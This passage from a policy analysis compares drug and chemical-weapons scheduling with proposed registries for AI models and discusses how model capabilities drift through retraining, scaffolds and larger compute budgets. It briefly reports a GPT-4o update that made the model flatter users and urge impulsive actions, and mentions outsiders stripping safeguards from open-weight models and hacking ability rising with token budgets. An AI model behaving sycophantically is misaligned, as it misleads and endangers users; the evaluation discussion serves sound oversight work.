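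That size made it hard to make the order permanent. Permanent control ordinarily requires evidence about a drug's effects, abuse and medical use, and none exists for many of these chemicals. Congress instead extended the temporary order, first until May 2021 and then repeatedly for short periods. The Congressional Research Service counted ten extensions, the last due to expire on 30 September 2025.

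The *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025), which became law on 16 July 2025, put the class in Schedule I permanently. Congress can do this without the scientific findings that the DEA needs. The Act lets the Attorney General publish a list of chemicals that meet the definition, which helps people follow the law, but a chemical missing from the list is still illegal if it meets the definition.

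#### Opioids outside the definition

Nitazenes are powerful opioids with a different chemical core from fentanyl's, so the class definition doesn't cover them. The DEA had to list seven of them by name in April 2022, and two years later it extended the temporary listing of three.

Some researchers had expected this kind of shift. After China brought fentanyl's relatives under control in 2019, a paper on another opioid, *Activation of μ‐opioid receptors by MT‐45*, warned in 2020 that other synthetic opioids might fill the gap. That year, 10 of the 46 new drugs that European countries reported for the first time were synthetic opioids. The timing fits the prediction but does not prove that the class bans caused the spread of nitazenes, because makers may have wanted them for their strength anyway.

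#### Harmless and useful compounds

Critics also complain that the fentanyl definition covers too much. Some chemicals in the class may do nothing, as proved true of benzylfentanyl and thenylfentanyl in the 1980s. Others might be useful medicines, but Schedule I makes them harder to study. The same worry arises when the DEA lists a single drug. Of the 50 public comments on MDMB-4en-PINACA, seven raised the possible effect on research. The DEA replied that scientists can register to work with Schedule I drugs.

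The 2025 Act partly addresses the research problem. A scientist who already holds a Schedule I registration can continue working on a newly listed substance by applying within 90 days, and some research with federal backing can begin 30 days after a notice. But the Act provides no quick way to remove a compound that proves harmless, though several other bills would have created one. To remove such a compound, the DEA has to go through the ordinary process or Congress has to pass another law.

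A 2019 bill would instead have defined the class by effect, listing every drug that activates the mu opioid receptor, through which morphine works. That definition would cover nitazenes and omit inactive relatives of fentanyl. But officials would have to test a new molecule to find out whether it was illegal, whereas a structural definition lets a laboratory decide from the molecule's shape alone.

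### Chemical weapons: lists for inspectors, a ban for everyone

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also has schedules, which determine the chemicals countries must declare and the sites inspectors visit, but not what the treaty bans. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no peaceful use, including sarin, VX and mustard agents, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but have modest commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ingredient of both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

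The ban itself is in Article II, which treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". Permitted purposes include industry, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The types and quantities must also fit the stated purpose, so a laboratory could justify holding a few grams of a nerve agent to test gas masks, but not several tonnes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

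Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents late in the Cold War, but the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention still did not list them when attackers used one against Sergei and Yulia Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The attack broke the treaty anyway, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichok families to Schedule 1. This was the first change to the schedules, and it took effect in June 2020.

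Two months later, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which administers the treaty, found a nerve agent in his samples that was similar to the new entries but not on the revised list. The general ban again covered it.

Because Novichoks were missing from Schedule 1, countries did not have to make the detailed declarations it requires for listed chemicals. The general ban also did not settle who was responsible for the two attacks, and Russia denied involvement in both.

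### What corresponds to these rules in AI?

A registry entry for one model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, resembles a drug schedule's entry for one compound. But JWH-018 is the same molecule in every packet, and any well-equipped laboratory can identify it, whereas a developer can retrain a model and keep its name. Officials could identify each version by a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's parameters, but even a trivial change to the parameters would produce a different code. A registry that relied on fingerprints alone would be easier to evade than the drug schedules, because changing a few numbers takes far less skill than designing a new drug.

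For AI models, the closest equivalent to a structural class is a technical description, such as all models above 10²⁵ FLOP or all models built from a listed one. A laboratory can determine a chemical's structure from a sample, but nobody can reliably determine training compute from a finished model. Chemicals with related structures also often have related effects, while DeepSeek-R1 showed that training compute can be a weak predictor of ability.

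A rule based on descent comes closer, because a fine-tuned copy usually keeps most of the original's parameters and officials can compare the two. It would miss distilled models, which can reproduce much of the original's capability without copying any of its parameters, just as OXIZIDs produce much of the effect of controlled drugs without sharing their structure. A capability test could catch distilled models, but someone would have to run it first, as with the 2019 opioid bill.

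Purpose is the hardest criterion to transfer to AI. Officials applying the Chemical Weapons Convention can infer purpose partly from quantity, since several tonnes of sarin have no innocent explanation. They would have no such clue with a general-purpose model, because people can use the same copy to repair software or to attack it. Rules based on purpose can govern what people do with models, as laws against hacking and biological weapons already do, but officials cannot use them to decide which models to register.

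The Convention's division of work would suit AI better than its definitions would. If general laws forbid the harmful conduct and the registry only decides whom officials watch, a model missing from the registry escapes notice, but misusing it is still illegal. Under the Controlled Substances Act, by contrast, a drug missing from the list can be legal to sell.

How broadly a class should be defined also depends on the penalties. Putting a drug in Schedule I exposes people to prison, so including thousands of untested chemicals is a serious step. A much broader definition is reasonable for a registry that only requires developers to file.

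The two industries also differ in how easily officials can reach suppliers. Cannabinoid makers are mostly anonymous and often abroad, and the German and British records suggest that bans worked best when they reached the source of supply. The companies that train the largest AI models have known addresses, large data centres and customers they want to keep, so officials can reach them directly, though this advantage disappears with open-weight models.

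## Can "substantially similar" rules and general bans close the gaps in a list?

Lawmakers can write a rule that covers unlisted drugs from the day someone makes them, instead of listing new drugs faster. In 1986 the United States extended drug control to chemicals similar enough to a listed drug. New Zealand in 2013 and the United Kingdom in 2016 went further and banned the sale of anything with a psychoactive effect (an effect on the mind) unless an exemption or an approval applied. All three countries also kept their lists.

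### The Federal Analogue Act

Congress aimed the Federal Analogue Act at underground chemists who changed a listed drug just enough to escape the schedules. Courts must treat an "analogue" as a Schedule I drug if the seller intends people to consume it. The definition, in 21 U.S.C. § 802(32)(A), has three clauses:

- (i) the substance has a chemical structure substantially similar to that of a drug in Schedule I or II;
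- (ii) it has a stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect substantially similar to, or greater than, that of such a drug;
- (iii) a particular person claims or intends that it will have such an effect.

An "or" stands between the second and third clauses, but nothing joins the first to the others. Prosecutors therefore argued that any one clause was enough. The omission looks like a drafting accident, because the House of Representatives had put "and" after the first clause and the word disappeared when Congress moved the text into a larger bill.

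In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), Judge Babcock held that an analogue must have a similar structure to a listed drug and also a similar effect, whether real, claimed or intended. Under the prosecutors' reading, an effect or a claim alone would be enough. Concentrated caffeine would then be an analogue, because it can be as stimulating as some listed drugs, and so would powdered sugar that a dealer passed off as cocaine. A 2004 appeal ruling, reproduced by FindLaw, lists several other courts that agreed with Babcock. The Supreme Court has assumed that both similarities are required, without deciding the question.

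### A compound that divided the chemists

The Forbes case concerned alpha-ethyltryptamine, or AET. Upjohn began selling it as an antidepressant in 1960 and withdrew it some years later because of toxic side effects. In 1992 it was not on any schedule, and anyone could still order it from two chemical manufacturers. Prosecutors charged Forbes and others with distributing it, treating it as an analogue of DMT and DET, two Schedule I hallucinogens.

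Two pharmacologists from the University of Colorado told the court that AET was not substantially similar to either drug. A DEA chemist said it was, because all three belong to the same chemical family, the tryptamines. A second DEA chemist disagreed, pointing to the nitrogen group at one end of the molecule, which is of a different type in AET. The first DEA chemist accepted that reputable scientists did not even agree on a method for judging similarity.

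Forbes also had unusually good grounds for thinking AET was legal. A federal prosecutor had declined to charge him over it in 1990 because the government's experts were divided, and Forbes had obtained the DEA report recording that decision.

Babcock dismissed the charges. Under the US Constitution, a criminal law is void for vagueness if people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors enforce it arbitrarily. He contrasted Forbes with a woman convicted of re-entering a military base. She could have found out where the boundary was, but nobody could have found out in advance whether AET was an analogue. His ruling covered only AET, so the Act remained in force.

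But the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar challenge in 2018 and again in a later case. The Fourth Circuit noted in one opinion that no federal appeals court had found the Act unconstitutional, though it added that fair notice might deserve consideration in the right case.

### What a seller has to know

Babcock was also troubled that, as he read the Act, a defendant could be guilty without knowing that the substance resembled an illegal drug. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that problem in McFadden v. United States (2015). McFadden had supplied a video store with "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. He labelled some of them "not for human consumption" or as containing no analogues of certain listed drugs. The trial judge let the jury convict him without finding that he knew the powders were controlled.

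The justices sent the case back, holding that prosecutors must prove knowledge in one of two ways. They can show that the seller knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was. Or they can show that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he had never heard of the Act. The justices added that a knowledge requirement makes a law less vague.

That protects a seller from prison if he honestly thought a powder was ordinary, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a new compound is an analogue. Chief Justice Roberts agreed with the result but doubted that knowing a drug's name should ever be enough. He pointed out that dextromethorphan and hydrocodone are both cough suppressants that people also use recreationally, but only hydrocodone is a controlled substance.

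### Does an uncertain boundary deter evasion?

The best argument for leaving "substantially similar" open is that a precise rule shows evaders exactly how far they can go. The US government made this argument in 2024 against Benjamin Galecki and Charles Ritchie, whose company, Zencense, sold a herbal product containing the synthetic cannabinoid XLR-11. They sold it before July 2012, and the DEA did not list XLR-11 until May 2013, so prosecutors could charge them only because the Analogue Act covered XLR-11 before it was listed.

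Prelogar, Argentieri and Romano (2024), in *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, defended the convictions. They cited the appeals court's reading of the Act, under which two chemicals must share most of their atoms and bonds in the same arrangement to count as substantially similar. An expert had testified that XLR-11 and the listed drug JWH-018 have an identical core. They also wrote that the company charged about 90 times the price of ordinary potpourri, hid stock in secret storage units and changed its ingredient each time the government listed the old one. Quoting a 1952 case, they argued that someone who "deliberately goes perilously close" to forbidden conduct takes the risk of crossing the line.

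In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, the defendants' lawyers, Felman, Yanes and Breslow (2024), replied that nobody could tell which chemicals were "substantially similar" to a listed one. Experts for both sides had agreed that no objective scientific standard existed, and the judge had told the jury to give the phrase its everyday meaning. The government does not publish which unlisted chemicals it regards as analogues. Each jury decides for itself, so the same chemical can be an analogue in one trial and legal in another. In its brief for McFadden, *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers had made the related complaint that appeals courts were using markedly different tests of structural similarity.

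The evidence for deterrence is weak. The Act had been in force for more than twenty years when synthetic cannabinoids reached American shops, and they spread anyway. Zencense followed the schedules closely and accepted the risk that the analogue rule would apply. Brisson (2020) concludes in *Ending the Creation of “Legal” Synthetic Drugs* that enforcement still lags behind the market. Enforcement is also slow, and the appeals court ruled on Zencense only in December 2023, more than eleven years after agents searched its warehouse.

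The uncertainty can also catch people who try to comply. In *United States v. Makkar* (2015), two Oklahoma shopkeepers had offered to let police test the incense they sold, and to stop selling it until the results came back. Prosecutors charged them under the Act, and a jury convicted them after the trial judge kept it from hearing about their offer. The Tenth Circuit set the convictions aside, and Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, called the meaning of "substantially similar" an open question.

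### The British general ban

The UK's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016 bans the production, sale and supply of any substance for human consumption that can produce a psychoactive effect, apart from exempted ones. The ban depends on a substance's effect rather than its similarity to a banned molecule, so a seller can't avoid it by changing the molecule if the product is still psychoactive. Ministers wanted to close the shops and websites that sold "legal highs", and to end the "cat and mouse" game in which new compounds replaced banned ones.

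They achieved the first aim. The Home Office's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2018) found that 332 retailers stopped selling these drugs and open sale largely ended. Use among adults fell considerably, mostly among people aged 16 to 24. The review cautions that the ban applied to the whole country at once, leaving no unaffected area for comparison, but it found no general fall in drug use that would explain the change.

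The second aim was not met. New substances continued to appear, and the Home Office suggests two reasons. Drugs listed under the older Misuse of Drugs Act carry heavier penalties, so chemists still gain by making drugs that are not on that list. Manufacturers also sell worldwide, so they keep designing around other countries' laws. Street dealers took over much of the trade. Use in prisons continued and in some cases increased. Deaths fell in England and Wales but rose significantly in Scotland. Humphries reviewed later data in *The United Kingdom's Psychoactive Substances Act 2016* (2022) and saw a gap between politically convenient legislation and real reductions in harm.

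Even this broad definition led to disputes in court. Defendants argued that nitrous oxide (laughing gas) and synthetic cannabinoids were not psychoactive, and that nitrous oxide was exempt as a medicine. The government won all these disputes. It is easier to decide whether a substance affects the mind than whether its molecule is "substantially similar" to another.

### New Zealand's approvals

The New Zealand Parliament's *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* bans psychoactive products unless they are approved, and provides that a product posing no more than a low risk of harm "should be approved". The ban covers any substance or device capable of inducing a psychoactive effect, with exemptions for food, alcohol, tobacco, medicines and drugs already on other lists.

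No product has ever received full approval. Products already on sale could get interim approval while officials wrote the detailed rules. The New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Interim product approvals* lists 53 products. Officials refused six and approved 47. All 47 later lost their approval, 11 through individual decisions and 36 when Parliament ended the interim scheme in May 2014.

The interim scheme shrank the market. In January 2014, according to Scoop's *Five Harmful Psychoactive Products off Shelves*, the minister counted 41 products in fewer than 170 shops, compared with 200 to 300 products in perhaps 3,000 to 4,000 shops before the Act. But the regulator had too few staff. *The New Zealand ´psycho´ psychoactive substances legislation* (Brown, 2015) reports that the regulator made few decisions and "all but seized up" from the start of 2014.

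The 2014 amendment then made approval practically impossible. It barred the expert committee from using animal trials as evidence that a product is safe, but still let it use some foreign animal trials as evidence of danger. This restriction is still in the Act. A health ministry official told Brown that no product could be approved at that time without animal testing.

Cost probably discourages applicants too. The New Zealand Ministry of Health charges NZ$175,000 for an application and NZ$88,000 a year after approval. It expects the first approval to take at least two years. According to its register, nobody has applied.

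The ministry's review concluded that the Act had not achieved its purpose of protecting health, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Legal high act failing to meet objectives*. Convictions rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017, and officials provisionally linked 40 to 45 deaths to psychoactive substances. The trade had moved underground, where nobody could control what the products contained.

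New Zealand is also adding specific items to its general ban. In April 2026 the government announced that large nitrous oxide canisters with no lawful use would automatically count as psychoactive substances. Recreational use of the gas was already illegal, but misuse kept growing, according to the health minister (New Zealand National Party, *Cracking down on nitrous oxide misuse*, 2026). The Act applies only when the main purpose is a psychoactive effect. This is presumably hard to prove for a gas that cafés use to whip cream, and naming the canisters makes it easier.

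An AI law could repeat New Zealand's mistake if it required developers to prove that a model was low-risk before anyone had agreed on what would count as proof. Such a law would work as a ban, even if lawmakers did not intend one.

### SB 1047's equivalence clause

A general ban on capable models would outlaw most of the useful ones, so the analogue rule is the closer precedent for a registry. California nearly adopted a similar rule. The version of SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered any model trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform at least similarly on commonly used benchmarks to a model trained above that threshold "in 2024".

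*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the second test was meant to keep the law current as training became more efficient. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the test with a requirement that a model cost more than $100 million to train, in addition to exceeding the compute threshold. As a result, the bill no longer covered cheap but capable models, and it also excluded cheap models that had used a lot of compute. The governor still vetoed the amended bill.

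Suppose the May 2024 clause were law, and a company used 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the main threshold, to train a model that it finished in December 2026. The company trained it partly on the outputs of a stronger model. Would the company's model be covered?

One approach is to ask how much compute would now match 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. If the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years the equivalent is

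C = 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ.

The clause does not specify whether "in 2024" means the methods of January or December that year, so t could be about three years or about two. The rates in the table are the three yearly estimates for training efficiency given earlier.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Equivalent compute, methods of January 2024 | Equivalent compute, methods of December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
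| 3-fold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 4-fold | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The company's 10²⁵ FLOP is above four of these figures and below two. The state would choose one of the four lower figures, the company would choose one of the two higher ones, and both could cite respectable research.

Benchmarks might not settle it either. Imagine that the model scores 88 in science, 74 in mathematics and 52 in coding, for an average of 71.3, while the state's experts put the 2024 reference at 85, 75 and 63, for an average of 74.3. The state would argue that the two are similar, that the model beats the reference in science, and that legislators wrote the clause to cover efficient models like this one.

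The company would answer that an 11-point deficit in coding is not similar performance. It would also dispute the reference scores, because no known model had reached 10²⁶ operations when the bill was before the legislature and experts had to estimate how such a model would score. Finally, it would point to the wording, which refers to what one could expect from the *quantity of computing power*. If the company's model does well because it learnt from a stronger model, the compute is not the reason.

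The clause's text favours the company and its purpose favours the state, so the penalty could decide which prevails. Babcock noted in Forbes that courts read criminal laws narrowly in favour of the accused, so the company would probably win if the penalty were criminal. A court would have less reason to read the clause so narrowly if the only consequence were a duty to file. An agency could settle the compute question by publishing an equivalent figure each year, though a company might challenge that figure in court unless the statute clearly let the agency set it.

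### Where the comparison with drugs fails

The imaginary dispute resembles Forbes, but it would be much easier to resolve. Testing a new drug such as AET on people is often unethical before anyone knows its dangers, so courts rely on animal studies, laboratory tests and experts who reason from the drug's structure. Officials can test an AI model directly on a thousand questions, and the company can repeat the same test. The two sides might still disagree about which questions to use, but a regulator can settle that by choosing them in advance.

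The advantage is limited because a badly run test can make a strong model look weak, as happened with DeepSeek-R1, and old reference models may be unavailable.

Requiring proof of knowledge is also harder to justify for AI developers than for shopkeepers. A shopkeeper may have no idea what is in a packet, so it is fair to make prosecutors prove that he knew, but an AI developer can find out what its model does by testing it. If a registry covered only developers who *knew* that their model matched the reference, they could avoid registration by not testing. SB 1047's phrase "could reasonably be expected" avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the developer actually knew.

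### Tests, rulings or civil duties?

Lawmakers could make an equivalence clause fairer by publishing the test, offering rulings in advance, or attaching only civil duties to it. For AI, a published test would help most. It would specify the benchmarks, the conditions for running them, the reference scores and the margin that counts as similar. If the rule covered models whose average score was no more than two points below the reference, the imaginary company would know that its model, three points below, was not covered.

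The drawback is that a company could aim for 2.1 points below. The better remedy is to let officials add such a model through a reasoned decision that applies from the date it is made, as the EU can already do for models below its compute threshold. The company would then have to register but would not be penalized for the months before the decision. Under the Analogue Act, by contrast, a seller learns whether a substance is covered only at trial, after the sale.

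Advance rulings are most useful for close cases, such as a model that scores well on one benchmark and badly on another. The Oklahoma shopkeepers were in effect asking for one. New Zealand's experience suggests that such a system needs a deadline and enough staff to meet it. A registry could promise an answer within 30 days, for example, and waive penalties for any company still waiting after that. It should also publish the reasons for each ruling, leaving out trade secrets, so that other companies do not have to ask the same question.

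Limiting the clause to civil duties would not make it clearer which models were covered, but it would make the penalty for a wrong guess much lighter. Galecki and Ritchie each received 20 years in prison, whereas a developer that misjudged a registry's equivalence clause would owe a late filing and perhaps a fine. Civil penalties would do little against anonymous street dealers, and British police made comparatively little use of the civil powers in the 2016 Act. Such penalties should work better on large AI developers, which officials can easily find.

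## How much does an AI model change after registration?

A published test can settle whether a model belongs on a registry on the day someone runs it. A month later the answer may be different, because of capability drift, which happens in three ways:

- The developer, or anyone else who holds the model's parameters (also called weights), trains it further.
- The parameters stay the same, but people get more out of them with better tools, prompts or scaffolds, or by letting the model compute for longer on each task.
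- The model and its use both stay the same, but newer models overtake it, or testers find an ability or a hazard that was there all along.

Officials could detect further training by comparing digital fingerprints of the parameters. For the other changes, the file would be identical before and after.

### New training under an old name

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. After seeing how the model behaved, OpenAI changed its standing instructions on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

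OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the few users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

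OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, all under the same name. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. The episode lasted about five days, less than the two weeks the EU gives a developer to file a notice. A regulator who had asked for OpenAI's test results before the launch would have seen good results.

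Versions of a model that share a name can also differ in dangerous abilities. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the newer version was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. A registry entry for "Mythos Preview" based on the older version would have been out of date. Moonshot, by contrast, used a new name, Kimi K3.1 Pro, when extra training more than doubled K3's hacking score.

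### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

An older dispute shows how easily people can misread such changes. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. In the best-known task, the models had to reason step by step about whether a number was prime. On 500 primes and 500 composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four because the June version skipped the reasoning. GPT-4 also got better at questions that required combining several facts.

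Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that a change in behaviour is not the same as a change in capability. In their account, a model acquires its abilities in pre-training, and later fine-tuning mostly affects which ones it displays. They also found a flaw in the first version of the study, which had tested only primes. When they added 500 composites, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither version was really checking for factors, so a change in guessing had looked like a large loss of mathematical skill.

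The 84 per cent figure comes from the revised study, which includes composites, but it does not answer the objection. Chen and colleagues drew those composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two-thirds of composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. Anyone who called numbers with those endings composite and all others prime would score about 84 per cent without doing any division. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with factors below 30 to rule out such shortcuts. The June version behaved differently, but the test does not show that GPT-4 had lost an ability.

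Their distinction still holds, but their claim that capabilities stay largely the same after pre-training is much less convincing now that reinforcement learning has produced models such as o3. OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update also shows that a change in behaviour alone can be serious enough for a developer to withdraw an update.

### Measuring the difference between two versions

Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, propose two ways to measure how much a modified model differs from the original. Their study, like the one by Hobbhahn and colleagues, was for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. One method gives each version a level in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences:

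d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

Suppose a model has ability levels of 3, 4, 2 and 5 before retraining and 3, 4, 4 and 4 afterwards. Adding up the differences gives a distance of 0 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this method because general-purpose models do many kinds of task. Its drawback for a registry is that it counts a loss of ability the same as a gain, and officials mostly need to know about gains.

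The other method compares the two versions' answers to individual questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would agree. If the versions agree on 90 per cent of questions and chance agreement is 60 per cent, the similarity is (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The questions can cover a single subject, such as virology, where a small change might matter a great deal.

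The two methods can give opposite results. On the prime-number questions, GPT-4's two versions would look very different, though their broad abilities might be almost the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues regard the threshold for each method as a policy choice and don't set one. They know of no way to predict the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model, and they doubt that one will be found soon. A developer therefore has to test the model after retraining it.

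### Retraining by outsiders

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain an open-weight model, and the amount required is often small. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques for improving finished models and found that fine-tuning typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the EU generally treats an outsider as the provider of a modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute, which is over 30 times what fine-tuning typically uses.

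The benefit of retraining depends on the task. *WHALE* (2026) compares retraining with an automated search for a better scaffold. On mathematics, retraining reached 15.42 per cent and the scaffold search 0.42 per cent. On a search task, a better scaffold alone raised retrieval accuracy from 26.88 to 60.61 per cent, while retraining alone helped modestly. The model wrote the search query, but the scaffold controlled which documents came back and how many.

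Outsiders can also remove a model's safeguards. This may not give the model any new abilities, but it lets users reach abilities that the safeguards had blocked. A capability test run without safeguards would produce much the same score before and after the removal. Unlike Anthropic with Mythos, the maker of an open-weight model cannot choose who gets a less restricted copy.

### More computation per task

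McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, measured how much better models perform when they can work for longer, using seven benchmarks and up to 12 leading models. In the main experiment, each model made ten separate attempts at every task, with a budget of 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt. It could submit up to 999 answers and summarise its earlier work when its context window was full. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right.

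The table gives the average gain when the budget rose from the top of its usual range to the larger amount.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
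| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because testers already use large budgets for them. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference.

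The gains in hacking are much larger. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete 80 per cent of the time. For the best models, the horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the token budget went from 2.5 million to 50 million. Models solved about 8 per cent of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On longer simulated attacks, AISI found gains of up to 59 per cent when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and the person running the model needed no particular technical skill.

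The models in these hacking tests were able to tell when they had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because an attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked. Such feedback would be unrealistic in an exam, and on Humanity's Last Exam it nearly doubled the gain from a larger budget.

Larger token budgets do not always help. When METR (2026) raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's own tasks from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models generally make better use of large budgets than older ones. Tests using a budget that was adequate for one generation may therefore underestimate the capabilities of the next.

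### Better scaffolds

Studies differ on how much scaffolds, also called harnesses, matter. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changed results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on tasks for a general assistant. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher on the harder tasks with the best scaffold than with the worst. The results contradicted Starace's prediction that the most capable models would depend least on their scaffolds.

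The 28-point gap probably overstates the effect of the scaffold's design, because the simplest scaffold had different tools from the other two. The figure also excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and the gap is 14 points if those count as failures.

Other studies found that changing the scaffold had little effect. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and found no significant difference in time horizon for either company's model. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On 45 hard software tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13 per cent of tasks, about the same share as rerunning the same scaffold. But one scaffold, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points below the others with one model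 and 14 points above one of them with another model.

These results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from replacing a poor or badly matched scaffold with a good one. Swapping one mature product for another would then make little difference on average. A registry entry based on a test with a good scaffold should therefore be more reliable than one based on a test with a weak scaffold, which could be badly wrong.

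A better scaffold can also make a model more reliable without giving it many new abilities. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, gave a small open-weight model an improved scaffold for predicting charges in legal cases. Its success rate on a single attempt rose by 25 percentage points, but the gain was only 3 points when a task counted as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeded. The improvement would therefore add little for an attacker who can keep trying, though it would matter more to someone who has only one chance.

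Sometimes an improved scaffold does add a new ability. One question in the same study asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved scaffold searched for a name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

### When only the measurements or the competition change

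In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its statistical analysis. The correction shortened the measured time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, though the models had not changed. If a registry had used those horizons, some entries would have needed correcting for that reason alone.

A larger test budget can raise a model's recorded ability even if the model hasn't changed. If officials first tested a model with 2.5 million tokens and later with 50 million, its recorded ability to hack might rise sevenfold. Attackers may have been using the larger budget from the start, in which case officials would only be learning about an ability that attackers already had.

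Models also lose their standing as competitors improve. AISI estimated that the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, according to AISI, its estimate had been 8 months. At the faster rate, the best horizon grows by a factor of

2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9

in a year. A model that was level with the best would have about a sixth of the leading horizon twelve months later. At the slower rate it would have about a third. Under the EU's moving standard, its developer could then ask for the model's removal from the list.

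### How large a gain would leave the entry unchanged?

Davidson and colleagues devised a measure in 2023 that makes it possible to compare these gains with the training compute on a registry. They called it the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained efficiently with compute C, and improve it with some technique. Then estimate C′, the compute that would have produced the same performance without the technique. The gain is

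C′ ÷ C.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" surveyed techniques for improving models that have already been trained. It measured each technique's gain as the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Teaching a small model to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine took about 0.1 per cent of its original training compute and produced a gain of more than 20 on some benchmarks. Asking a model to think step by step took no training and produced a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks, though the answers took about ten times as much computation.

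A model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is below the EU threshold. With a gain of 5, it would perform on the relevant task like a model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, but its recorded compute would barely change.

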